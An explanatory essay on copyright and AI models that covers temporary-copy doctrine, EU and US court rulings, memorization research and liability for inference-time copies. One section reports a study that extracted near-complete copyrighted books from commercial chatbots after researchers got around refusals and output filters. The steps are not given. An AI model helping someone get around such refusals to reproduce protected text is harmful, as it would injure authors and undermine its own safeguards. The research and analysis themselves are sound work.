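In much of what engineers call streaming, the training machines read a corpus piece by piece from cloud storage instead of downloading all of it first. The corpus still sits on a server, and that copy needs its own justification. If the server belongs to somebody else, its owner may have to justify the copy instead of the developer, but the pieces still pass through the developer's memory.

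True streaming from the web is possible in principle. The illustrative run above needs about 2.2 million tokens a second, or roughly nine megabytes of plain text, although the web pages containing that text are far larger. Streaming is harder in practice because developers want to remove duplicates across the whole collection, which requires storing at least a fingerprint of each text. They also want to repeat a run exactly when something goes wrong, which is difficult if the web pages have changed.

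If a developer streamed its training data through very small buffers, a court in New York could find that it had made no copy. There would then be nothing to excuse, and it wouldn't matter whether an article came from a newspaper's site or a pirate site. In California, the same developer would be relying on a point that *MAI* left undecided. Streaming would not address memorization anywhere, because a model can memorize a text that its developer never saved.

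In the EU, streaming the training data would meet the two conditions that a stored corpus fails, leaving the disputes over lawful use and economic value. Copyright owners can opt out of the TDM exception but not the temporary-copy exception, so a developer whose copies met all five conditions could train on the articles of a publisher that had expressly refused. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, and the three-step test, which the CJEU used against the film-streaming device in *Filmspeler*, would provide one.

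### A photograph in Hamburg

The German non-profit LAION built a dataset of nearly six billion captions paired with links to pictures, which has been used to train image generators. The dataset does not contain the pictures themselves, but LAION had to download each one to check with software whether its caption matched. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading.

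In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that Germany's version of the temporary-copy exception did not cover the copies LAION made when it downloaded pictures to analyse them. LAION said that its software had deleted the files automatically. The court found that the copies weren't transient, because LAION had deliberately programmed the deletion. It also found that they weren't incidental, because LAION had downloaded the pictures on purpose, as a step before the analysis.

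The first of these reasons is doubtful, because somebody programs every automatic deletion, including the one in Infopaq's software, and the CJEU was concerned with whether a person has to act or decide each time. The second is stronger and matters more for AI training, because it applies to almost any developer that collects data first and processes it later. It would apply less naturally to a batch, which the training step itself loads and overwrites.

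LAION won anyway. The court applied the exception for scientific research in Article 3 of the 2019 directive because it considered building the dataset to be text and data mining for non-commercial research. Copyright owners can't opt out of that exception, so the agency's terms made no difference. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* notes that the court left open whether Article 4, the general text and data mining exception that commercial developers rely on, also applied.

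In December 2025, the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal and held that the German version of Article 4 also covered the download. The directive requires an opt-out for online material to be machine-readable, and the court decided that terms written in ordinary language did not meet that standard with the technology of 2021, when LAION made the copy. The date matters because software now reads ordinary language very well.

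Both courts were ruling on a check that came before training, so neither had to decide anything about training batches or model weights. The temporary-copy exception did not cover even a file that LAION deleted, so it would be unlikely to protect a developer that keeps one.

### The Advocate General on training

*Like Company* gave the CJEU a chance to say whether training involves reproduction at all. According to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the Hungarian court asked whether a model reproduces works in training when it learns by observing and matching patterns and, if so, whether the TDM exception applies to lawfully accessible works. It did not ask about the temporary-copy exception. The facts in the request describe Gemini as not storing copies of the data collected "but rather it converts them into tokens". That contrast is unhelpful because a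 tokenized article is still a copy.

The European Copyright Society had urged the judges to be cautious because, it said, the facts of the reference were unclear and its effects could be far-reaching. Szpunar's opinion of 3 November 2026 is similarly cautious. He called the training questions hypothetical, partly for lack of evidence but also, according to the CJEU's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. The second reason would hold even with that evidence, because Like Company relies only on the special right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company confirmed at the hearing that it claims no copyright in the articles.

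Szpunar still answered the questions, but in point 3 of his opinion he reserves the right to refine his views on the hypothetical matters in future cases. His headings divide the copying into "stages prior to training and training per se" and "the trained model in itself". The Munich judges made a similar distinction between preparing the data and what remained in OpenAI's models.

His conclusion that training involves reproduction has academic support. Verfassungsblog (2025) had predicted it because the reproduction right is broad. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argued only that training may involve reproduction. Opinion is divided on whether a model's weights are copies. After the hearing in March, Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, called one line of Szpunar's questions particularly problematic because he thought it treated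 weights like copies. Guadamuz is one of the six professors behind the Google-funded study by Bonadio and colleagues.

Szpunar found reproduction, but he thinks the text and data mining exception generally permits training and that the three-step test doesn't require a narrower reading. This matters more to developers than any argument about duration, because the exception, in Article 4, lets them keep their copies for as long as text and data mining requires. A stored corpus can therefore be lawful under Article 4, even though it has almost no chance of qualifying for the temporary-copy exception.

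*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the exception's limits. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or get around technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a website, or through Google's own signal, Google-Extended. He thinks a reservation in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. This view is compatible with the Hamburg appeal ruling, which concerned the technology of 2021, but it would probably lead to a different result for a picture downloaded today.

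It is hard for a publisher to tell whether a developer obeyed its opt-out. Szpunar refers to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. Such a summary may show that a developer used news sites without showing that it used a particular article. Like Company, for example, failed to prove that Google had trained on its work.

At the beginning of November the judges had only started deliberating and had set no date for their judgment. Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) quotes Eleonora Rosati, a law professor there whose work Szpunar cites, as saying that Szpunar wants the court to leave the training questions unanswered. If the court follows him, his view of training will remain only persuasive advice, and national courts will continue to decide those questions without a ruling from Luxembourg.

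### Why American defendants plead fair use

By Lemley and Cooper's count, more than a hundred pending lawsuits in the United States accuse generative AI companies of infringement. A defendant in any of them could argue that its batches exist too briefly to count as copies. Courts have decided the leading cases on fair use instead, probably because a developer that won on the batches would still need fair use for the corpus and the token files. A successful fair use defense can cover every copy at once, including any in the weights.

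In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup considered training "exceedingly transformative" and excused all the copies made for it as fair use. His ruling also covers the compressed copies that he assumed the finished models held. He was persuaded because no infringing text reached the public. The plaintiffs did not allege that any had, and Anthropic ran software between the model and its users to block it. He said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

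The order gives some support to the idea that a copy in the weights can be fair use, but only for a company that keeps the weights private and controls the output. A developer that publishes its weights can't rely on that part of the reasoning.

Alsup treated Anthropic's central library as a separate use with its own purpose, so the more than seven million pirated books in it did not share the protection he gave to training. Duration matters here because Anthropic wanted to keep the books whether or not it ever trained on them. A developer that held a text only for as long as a training run needed it would have had no library to defend. The source would still have troubled Alsup, since he doubted that any infringer could justify downloading pirated copies of books it could have bought.

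Two days later, in the same California court, Judge Vince Chhabria took a different view of downloads in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where Meta had also obtained books from shadow libraries. Chhabria held that a court must judge the download by its ultimate purpose, training Llama, and ruled for Meta on fair use. Under his approach, it matters little how long Meta kept the files or how many intermediate copies it made, as long as they all served that purpose.

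Earlier in the case, in 2023, the judge had dismissed as "nonsensical" the plaintiffs' claim that the Llama models were themselves adaptations of their books. By the time of the fair use ruling, there was evidence that Llama would not produce more than 50 words from any of those books, even when prompts were designed to extract them. This fits the later extraction results for *Sandman Slim*, but the evidence didn't cover *Harry Potter*, whose author wasn't a plaintiff.

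Meta's victory was narrow. Chhabria wrote that training on protected works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works, but the plaintiffs barely argued this point and offered no real evidence for it. Alsup dismissed the same concern, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. The two judges disagree about what would defeat fair use, but neither suggests that the training copies are so short-lived that they don't need a fair use defense.

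In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. It trained the engine on questions and answers that a contractor had written using Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that appear above a court's opinion. Ross argued that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step, since its software turned them into numerical data and never showed them to users. Bibas noted that the older decisions excusing intermediate copying concerned computer code, which the defendants had to copy to reach the unprotected ideas inside it, and he saw no such need here. He stressed that Ross's system was not generative AI.

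Bibas then allowed an early appeal to the Third Circuit on two questions, whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair. Neither question concerns how long Ross's copies lasted, so the appeal would not settle what counts as a temporary copy.

### The Copyright Office's 2025 report

In its May 2025 report on AI training, the Copyright Office considers that assembling a dataset plainly involves reproduction, as does copying it to fast storage for training. It says that batches may or may not last long enough to infringe. This is more cautious than its own 2001 test, under which a batch would be a copy because a processor can read it.

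The Office expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to. In its view, research was most likely to qualify, and commercial training was least likely to when developers copy vast numbers of works to make content that competes with those works, especially if they got the works illegally. It took the possibility of market dilution seriously, as Chhabria did a few weeks later.

The Office thinks a model's weights may or may not contain a copy of a work used in training, depending on whether the model has retained substantial protected expression from that work. If it has, anyone who copies the weights may be infringing, including a company that downloads the finished model and had no part in training it.

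## How much text can be recovered from a model

If a model is a copy only of the works it has retained, as the Copyright Office thinks, somebody has to find out which works those are. Researchers test for this by giving the model the beginning of a passage and measuring how likely it is to continue in the author's exact words. Inspecting the weights doesn't help, because even the engineers who train a model usually can't tell where in its billions of numbers a particular text might be.

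### The chance of an exact continuation

To reproduce a passage exactly, the software has to pick the right token every time, so the chance of getting the whole passage is the product of the chances for its tokens. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ be the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens, each calculated from the prompt and the correct tokens before it. Then

P = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

If the software chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, the passage takes 1/P attempts on average.

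Researchers commonly test passages of 50 tokens, which is about 37 words. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, the probability P of generating the whole passage in one attempt is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If each token's probability is 0.90, P is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and the passage takes about 194 attempts on average. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, which is only 63% after 194 attempts and reaches 95% after about 580.

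Longer passages are much harder to recover. At a probability of 0.90 per token, a 100-token passage takes about 37,600 attempts on average. A model that reproduces page after page of a novel must therefore give nearly every correct token a probability close to 1.

Someone who has a model's weights can calculate how likely the model is to reproduce a passage without repeatedly generating text. They run the real passage through the model once, read off the probability of each correct token and multiply those probabilities together. This lets researchers measure probabilities far too small to observe by generating samples. Companies that sell access to a chatbot mostly show only the finished text, so outside researchers have to generate many outputs and count how many contain the passage.

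### Two hundred books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books could be extracted from 14 models that anyone can download, including versions of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train Llama. The researchers picked 100 books at random and deliberately chose the other 100, which included famous titles, obscure ones, and works by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

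For each book, the researchers prompted a model with 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They repeated this every ten characters to the end of the book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby* alone. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one in 1,000 attempts.

Most of the models had memorized little or none of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that reach a given probability. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

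| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
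| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Models of similar size also memorized different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6%. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of the same size.

The length of the prompt also affects how much text can be extracted. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low score on the standard test is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a book.

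A high score doesn't mean a user could get the book, either. The researchers supplied the real text before each passage, so anyone using this method to obtain a novel would already need at least half of it. *Harry Potter* was an exception because the model could continue from its own output. The copy that Llama 3.1 70B generated from the book's opening words scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences came from formatting or American spelling. Lemley and Cooper report that the same program produced hundreds of pages of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from the novel's first sentence.

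### Thirteen books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a chatbot train it to refuse requests for protected text and often filter its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether whole books could still be extracted. In August and September 2025 they tried thirteen books on four commercial models, supplying only a short piece of each book's opening. They counted text only if it formed near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words in the same order as in the book.

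The table shows their best results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost of the main run | Did it refuse the first request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

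The researchers had to get around refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1 before either model would reproduce the book. Gemini did so without this step, but its safeguards against reciting protected text cut off its output in early trials until the researchers changed how they ran it. Grok's safeguards never blocked text from this book.

Besides *Harry Potter*, Claude produced more than 94% of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and of two books out of copyright in the United States, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other runs recovered 10% of the book or less, and none of the four models produced any of the romance novel *The Duchess War*.

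These numbers show what is possible but are a poor guide to what is typical, because the researchers mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized, adjusted the settings separately for each model, and reported the most successful run. These choices also make the table unsuitable for ranking the companies. GPT-4.1's low score partly reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter, and that refusal is not evidence that the rest of the book is missing from its weights.

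A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 produced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, which is several times the length of an ordinary news article.

The companies have since released newer models, so these results may not apply to the current ones. By the end of November 2025, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. But a copyright owner can sue over past copies, so the results remain relevant to claims about the older versions.

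### Why a small file can hold whole books

Developers often reply that a model is too small to contain its training data. In Getty's case, the training images took up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, a ratio of about 64,000 to 1. Lemley and Cooper quote Stability's former chief executive, Emad Mostaque, boasting in 2022 that the company had "squished" two billion images, a hundred terabytes in all, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That leaves one or two bytes per image, too little to store even a tiny thumbnail.

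In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure memorization capacity directly. They trained small language models on random strings of tokens, which have no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better only by memorizing them. As the researchers added data, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (a weight in the model). With ordinary text, the models memorized until they nearly reached capacity and then began to replace particular details with general patterns.

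The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain. Lemley and Cooper warn that the experiment differed considerably from how companies train commercial models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment on another family of small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about two bits from training models on invented facts.

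Even so, the estimates allow a rough calculation. At 3.6 bits each, 70 billion parameters could hold about 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.017 bits per token. Storing ordinary prose takes far more, even with the model's general knowledge of the language. If a model that wasn't trained on a book would give each correct token a probability of 0.3, remembering the exact token takes log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits. If the model's capacity were spread evenly over its training data, it couldn't store a single page exactly.

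But a model doesn't have to spread its capacity evenly. If all 252 billion bits went to certain texts, they would be enough for about 145 billion tokens, around 1% of the training data. The first *Harry Potter* book has a little over 100,000 tokens, so that is enough for about 1.4 million novels of that length. At 0.8 bits per parameter, there would still be room for more than 300,000. These are upper limits, since a useful model needs most of its capacity for other things, but one book would take up very little space.

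The capacity argument therefore rebuts only the claim that a model is a copy of all its training data, so it didn't help Suno against a claim about six works.

An average extraction rate also doesn't show how memorized text is spread across books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of the passages that Cooper and colleagues sampled at random from Books3. Across 200,000 books, that average could mean that the model had memorized 1,200 books completely and nothing from the others, or about two pages of every 300-page book. The book-by-book results are closer to the first possibility, since the model had memorized nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and almost nothing of David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly*. But those results cover only about one book in a thousand, and the researchers chose half of those books deliberately, so the results don't show how many of the 200,000 books a model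 has largely memorized.

### Repetition and other causes

Repetition in the training data is the best-established cause of memorization. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, summarizes earlier findings. In 2022, one team found that deleting exact duplicates from the training data reduced verbatim memorization about tenfold. Another found that memorization rose steadily each time the number of copies multiplied. Later work found that near-duplicates, which differ by a few words, contributed about 80% as much to memorization as exact duplicates.

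This helps explain why models memorize so much of famous books. People quote them on fan sites, in reviews and in school essays, so the same sentence can appear many times in the training data even if the developer used the book only once. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which appear widely online. A model can therefore memorize a famous passage even if its developer never used the book.

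Less text seems to be recoverable from books that few people read. *RECAP* (2025) recovered far fewer passages from GPT-4.1 for five little-known public-domain books than for popular ones. But *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, showed little difference between popular and unpopular books, at least in models much smaller than the commercial ones. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, and so may training data, because GPT-4.1 may never have been trained on the obscure books it can't recite.

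The Hubble experiments also repeated passages a controlled number of times, which showed that whether memorization is detected can depend on the measure. For Wikipedia passages, a sensitive measure of how well the model predicted the text detected memorization at 4 copies, while a test that required exact reproduction detected it only at 16.

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examined fine-tuning, the further training a developer gives a finished model on a smaller dataset. Whether the model memorized a passage depended largely on how many of the passage's short word sequences also appeared elsewhere in that dataset. A text that appears only once can therefore be at risk of memorization if many of its phrases appear elsewhere in the dataset.

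Larger models also memorize more. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), passages that the smallest Llama 2 model had only a low probability of reproducing were often very easy to extract from the largest. In the same experiments, exact matching missed passages in which the model changed a few tokens, so tests that require an exact match undercount memorization.

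*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the memorization in Pythia models happens early in training. Pythia is a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. An early checkpoint may therefore already contain memorized text.

Developers can reduce memorization by changing several of these causes. They choose the model's size, whether to remove duplicates and whether to repeat sources they value. They have much less control over how often other people have quoted a book online.

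### What a match proves in court

A copyright owner who finds their text in a model's output still has to show that it came from the weights. The model might have produced it by chance, copied it from the prompt or retrieved it from the web.

A model can complete short passages correctly by chance, so long matches are much stronger evidence of memorization, though they are rarer. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training ended and 5,000 from afterwards. When they asked for 10 tokens, the model completed 7.5% of the older passages exactly. From the newer passages, they estimated that ordinary predictability would produce a rate of about 1.8%, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was good guessing. With 50 tokens, the rate for older passages fell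 to 0.74%, and the only match among the newer passages turned out to be text that had been available earlier.

The comparison text also has to be the right kind. For books, the same researchers compared each title with a later one by the same author that the model couldn't have seen, such as *The Hunger Games* with its 2025 prequel. The prequel quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so they removed such quotations before using it as a baseline. They found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*.

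Some of that evidence concerns passages that would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be far likelier than comparable new text, which shows that the model retains something of the passage. But someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ random samples for a 95% chance of producing it, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand samples a second. Whether such a passage counts as a copy depends on whether the law requires it to be easy to extract.

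Morris and colleagues object more broadly that output doesn't prove memorization, because people can prompt a language model to produce almost any text. That is a good reason to distrust a single striking example, but comparing the results with those for text the model has never seen largely answers the objection.

The prompt is the second possible source. If a user types the first line of *Harry Potter* and asks the model to repeat it, the result doesn't show that the model memorized the line. Cooper and colleagues confirmed that a chatbot asked to repeat text does so equally well for training text and new text. A prompt can also supply the words in less obvious ways, and a dispute that may reach the courts centres on this.

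*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that three commercial models could reproduce as much as 85–90% of some books after further training. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) wrote that current and prospective plaintiffs had approached him about citing the result, and that he considered its main measure invalid. The measure counted any run of five matching words and pooled the matches from 100 outputs for each section of a book. The prompts also summarized the section the model was supposed to recall, with the characters and events in the original order, so a capable model could produce some of the author's phrases just by expanding the summary.

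The paper partly answers this by finding almost no correlation between how closely the summaries resembled the originals and the length of the longest match. This is evidence that the long matches, some of them hundreds of words, are genuine, as Cooper accepts, but it doesn't support the 85–90% figure, because the length of the longest match is little evidence of where thousands of five-word matches came from. In 24 of the 243 tests, the measure put memorization at 20–51% of a book even though no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its section.

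Cooper co-wrote several competing studies, so he isn't a neutral critic, but he is right that an important control is missing. The researchers could have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended, which would have shown how high the score goes when the models can't have memorized the text.

Web retrieval is easier to rule out. A model running offline on a researcher's own computer cannot fetch text, and GEMA got its lyrics from ChatGPT without a web search. Dates can also show whether text came from the web, as they did in the ANI case, where the articles were newer than the models' training data. A publisher that tests a chatbot with search switched on can show that the answer copies its article, but not that the weights contain the article.

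Even a test that excludes all of these proves memorization only of the passages it recovers. A test that recovers nothing doesn't prove that the work is absent from the weights or that the developer never trained on it.

Because a model can memorize much more of a famous book than of an average one, a developer can't answer J.K. Rowling's publisher by pointing out that its model has memorized less than 1% of the books it was trained on. An unknown novelist also can't rely on the model's memorization of *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues think these differences make memorization a poor subject for class actions, in which one lawsuit represents many owners whose claims have to raise common questions.

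Llama 3.1 70B retained almost nothing of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. For *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff, the later test against a matched book found evidence that the model had memorized 31.3%. This doesn't strictly conflict with the 50-word limit in the court's evidence, because the later test measured passages of only about 37 words. But the difference suggests that Coates had a much stronger argument than Kadrey that the weights contain part of his book.

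## Copies made when the model runs, and who makes them

If the weights of Llama 3.1 70B contain part of Ta-Nehisi Coates's book, anyone who runs the model makes another copy of that part by loading the weights into memory. A chatbot that searches the web also copies the pages it fetches, and its answer can be a copy too. Courts have to decide whether each copy counts under copyright law and whether the company or the user made it.

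### Loading the weights

Before running a model, a computer copies the model's weights from disk into memory, usually on a GPU. The court in *MAI v. Peak* held that loading a program from disk into RAM makes a new copy. By the same reasoning, each load of a model's weights makes another copy of a novel if the weights embody it, but not otherwise.

How long the loaded copy lasts depends on how people run the model. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Loading it from a disk that delivers 5 gigabytes a second takes 28 seconds, and the model might then write a 500-token answer in ten seconds. Providers would spend most of their time loading if they reloaded the model for every question, so they load the weights once and keep them in memory. The durations below are illustrative.

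| Situation | How long the weights stay in memory | Multiple of Cablevision's 1.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Someone loads a small model on a laptop, asks one question and quits | 30 seconds | 25 |
| A laptop program unloads the model after five idle minutes | At least 5 minutes | 250 |
| A company runs the model overnight | 12 hours | 36,000 |
| A chatbot provider leaves a server running | 1 week | 504,000 |

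In the United States, only the first row, where the copy lasts seconds, leaves much room for argument. The copies in the other rows look like those in *MAI*, because nothing overwrites the weights while the model is in use.

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so the software divides the weights among several, and perhaps no single chip could reproduce a memorized passage. Dividing the weights probably doesn't help the provider, because the chips produce the passage together, just as a film on two reels is still a copy. Section 117(a) probably doesn't help either, because it covers only computer programs, and a memorized novel isn't one.

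In the EU, where even a briefly held fragment can be a reproduction, the provider would need an exception. It could argue that the loaded copy has no value beyond running the model, just as the copies in Mrs Murphy's decoder had no value beyond letting people watch football. But if the weights on the disk already infringe, the loaded copy comes from an unlawful source, like the streams in *Filmspeler*.

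The extra copies seldom increase an American damages award, because statutory damages are set per work, not per copy. They matter more for when and where a company can be sued. Each new infringement starts its own three-year period for suing, so a new claim could arise whenever a server restarts and reloads a model trained long ago. A company that loads a model somebody else trained also makes a copy, in the place where its servers are.

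### Pages fetched to answer a question

Retrieval-augmented generation can copy works that were not in the model's training data. Software turns the user's question into a search, fetches some of the results, strips out menus and advertisements, and puts the remaining text into the model's input. An article's text stays in memory at least until the model finishes its answer. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds, five times as long as any data stayed in Cablevision's longer buffer.

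When the user asks a follow-up question, the software usually sends the model the earlier conversation again, sometimes with the fetched pages. Some providers keep the processed input in memory for a while to avoid processing it again. A half-hour conversation could therefore involve one copy that lasts half an hour or a dozen that last six seconds each, and the user couldn't tell which.

A copy of a retrieved page that lasts six seconds is as hard to classify under American law as a copy of a training batch. Retrieval fits the Fourth Circuit's idea of data in transit a little better than training does, because the page is on its way from a publisher to someone who asked for information. But a chatbot usually rewrites the page before delivering it, unlike a telephone company carrying a call, and the safe harbour for carriers excludes anyone who alters the content. A provider would probably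 have to rely on fair use, where the answer's effect on the publisher's market would matter far more than how long the copy lasted.

In his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) considers retrieval an online use of a press publication, so the EU's special right for press publishers applies to it, but not to training. He accepts that retrieval may involve technical reproductions, which he says are "legally relevant or freely permitted" depending on the circumstances.

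According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), two circumstances decide whether a chatbot's use of an article falls within the publisher's reproduction right. One is unlawful access, particularly if the chatbot gets around an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, that restricts access or extraction. The other is an answer that recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. An answer that relates only the facts is permitted.

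Suppose a chatbot fetches an article from a Dublin newspaper. If it evades the paywall, the copying is relevant under copyright law even if the answer reports only a single fact and uses none of the newspaper's wording. If the article is free to read, the copying is permitted when the answer gives the facts in two plain sentences, but relevant when the answer retells the article closely enough to replace it.

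The fetched text might stay in memory for the same six seconds in each example, so duration doesn't explain the different results. In the last example, whether the fetch is lawful also depends on what the model writes afterwards. That is awkward for an engineer, but the printed cover sheet in *Infopaq* similarly affected whether the earlier steps were lawful.

Like Company's own example probably fails this test. Its article was free to read on a site funded by advertising. A user named the site and asked Gemini to summarize its report on the singer who wanted dolphins in Lake Balaton. As Rijo recounts, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that held 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics who feared for the animals and the environment. None of this was in the article, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. The answer was inaccurate, but it wasn't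 the publisher's expression.

Google argued that publishers who put articles on the open web implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. Szpunar rejected this argument, though the judge in *Field v. Google* had accepted a similar one about cached pages. Szpunar also thinks that paraphrasing alone doesn't exempt an answer from the law. Bonadio and colleagues are more favorable to providers, arguing that summaries fall outside the press publishers' right if they paraphrase and use no more than "very short extracts".

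Under his test, a publisher that depends on advertising can still lose its readers to accurate summaries of its facts and have no claim. It is also unclear whether a robots.txt file would count as an effective technical measure, because it is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. Cornelißen notes that a new robots.txt signal, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect, covers training but not retrieval.

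An author suing over ordinary copyright might need to show less than Szpunar's test requires. Under *Infopaq*, copying eleven original words can be enough, whether or not the reader still needs the rest of the article. Szpunar was interpreting a right that protects a publisher's investment, so the judges may not apply his test to authors.

### Who pressed "record"

In American law, only the person whose own act makes the copy infringes directly. Courts call that act volitional conduct. The rule comes from a 1995 California case, *Netcom*, in which a subscriber posted someone else's work and the internet provider's computers automatically reproduced it. The judge held that direct liability requires "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when a third party merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy.

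*Cablevision* extended the rule well beyond internet providers. The Second Circuit had to decide whether the recordings on the company's hard disks were made by Cablevision, which had designed and maintained a system that existed only to make copies, or by the customer who had ordered that system to copy a particular programme.

The court in Cablevision decided that the customer made the copies. It reasoned that the person who presses the button on a video recorder makes the recording, not the machine's manufacturer or owner. Cablevision's customers also pressed a button, and the court thought it made little difference that the machine was in the company's building.

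The trial judge compared Cablevision with a copy shop that assembles course packs for professors, which infringes directly even though the professor orders the copying. The Second Circuit rejected the comparison because a shop's employee decides to operate the machine, while Cablevision's system carried out customers' commands automatically. The court thought the company was more like a shopkeeper who charges customers to use a photocopier.

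Cablevision chose which channels to offer but had no control over the programmes on them. The court contrasted this with video on demand, where the company selects each film and makes it available in advance. The court left open whether someone who contributes enough to a copy could be directly liable for it even though another person made it.

Two parts of this reasoning affect AI. Cablevision's buffers filled whether or not anyone pressed "record". A chatbot provider likewise loads its model's weights before any user types a question, so it can't blame its users for that copy. The judges were also comfortable with a narrow rule on direct liability because they expected contributory liability, the responsibility for helping others infringe, to protect copyright owners, which was a reasonable expectation in 2008. They wrote that the doctrine "stands ready to provide adequate protection".

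### Responsibility in Europe

European courts give less weight to who starts the copying. In *VCAST* (2017), the CJEU considered an Italian service that, like Cablevision's, let customers record television programmes on remote servers. The company said its customers were making private copies, which Italian law allowed. The court held that the company couldn't rely on the private copying exception, because it also gave customers access to the programmes, which required the copyright owners' permission.

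In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The prompts were simple, and OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and operated them, so the judges thought the models had largely determined what the answers contained.

Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it hasn't taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. Under this test, a provider isn't liable for every infringing answer. Cornelißen points out that Szpunar doesn't specify which measures would be enough, so a provider can't yet know whether its filter is sufficient.

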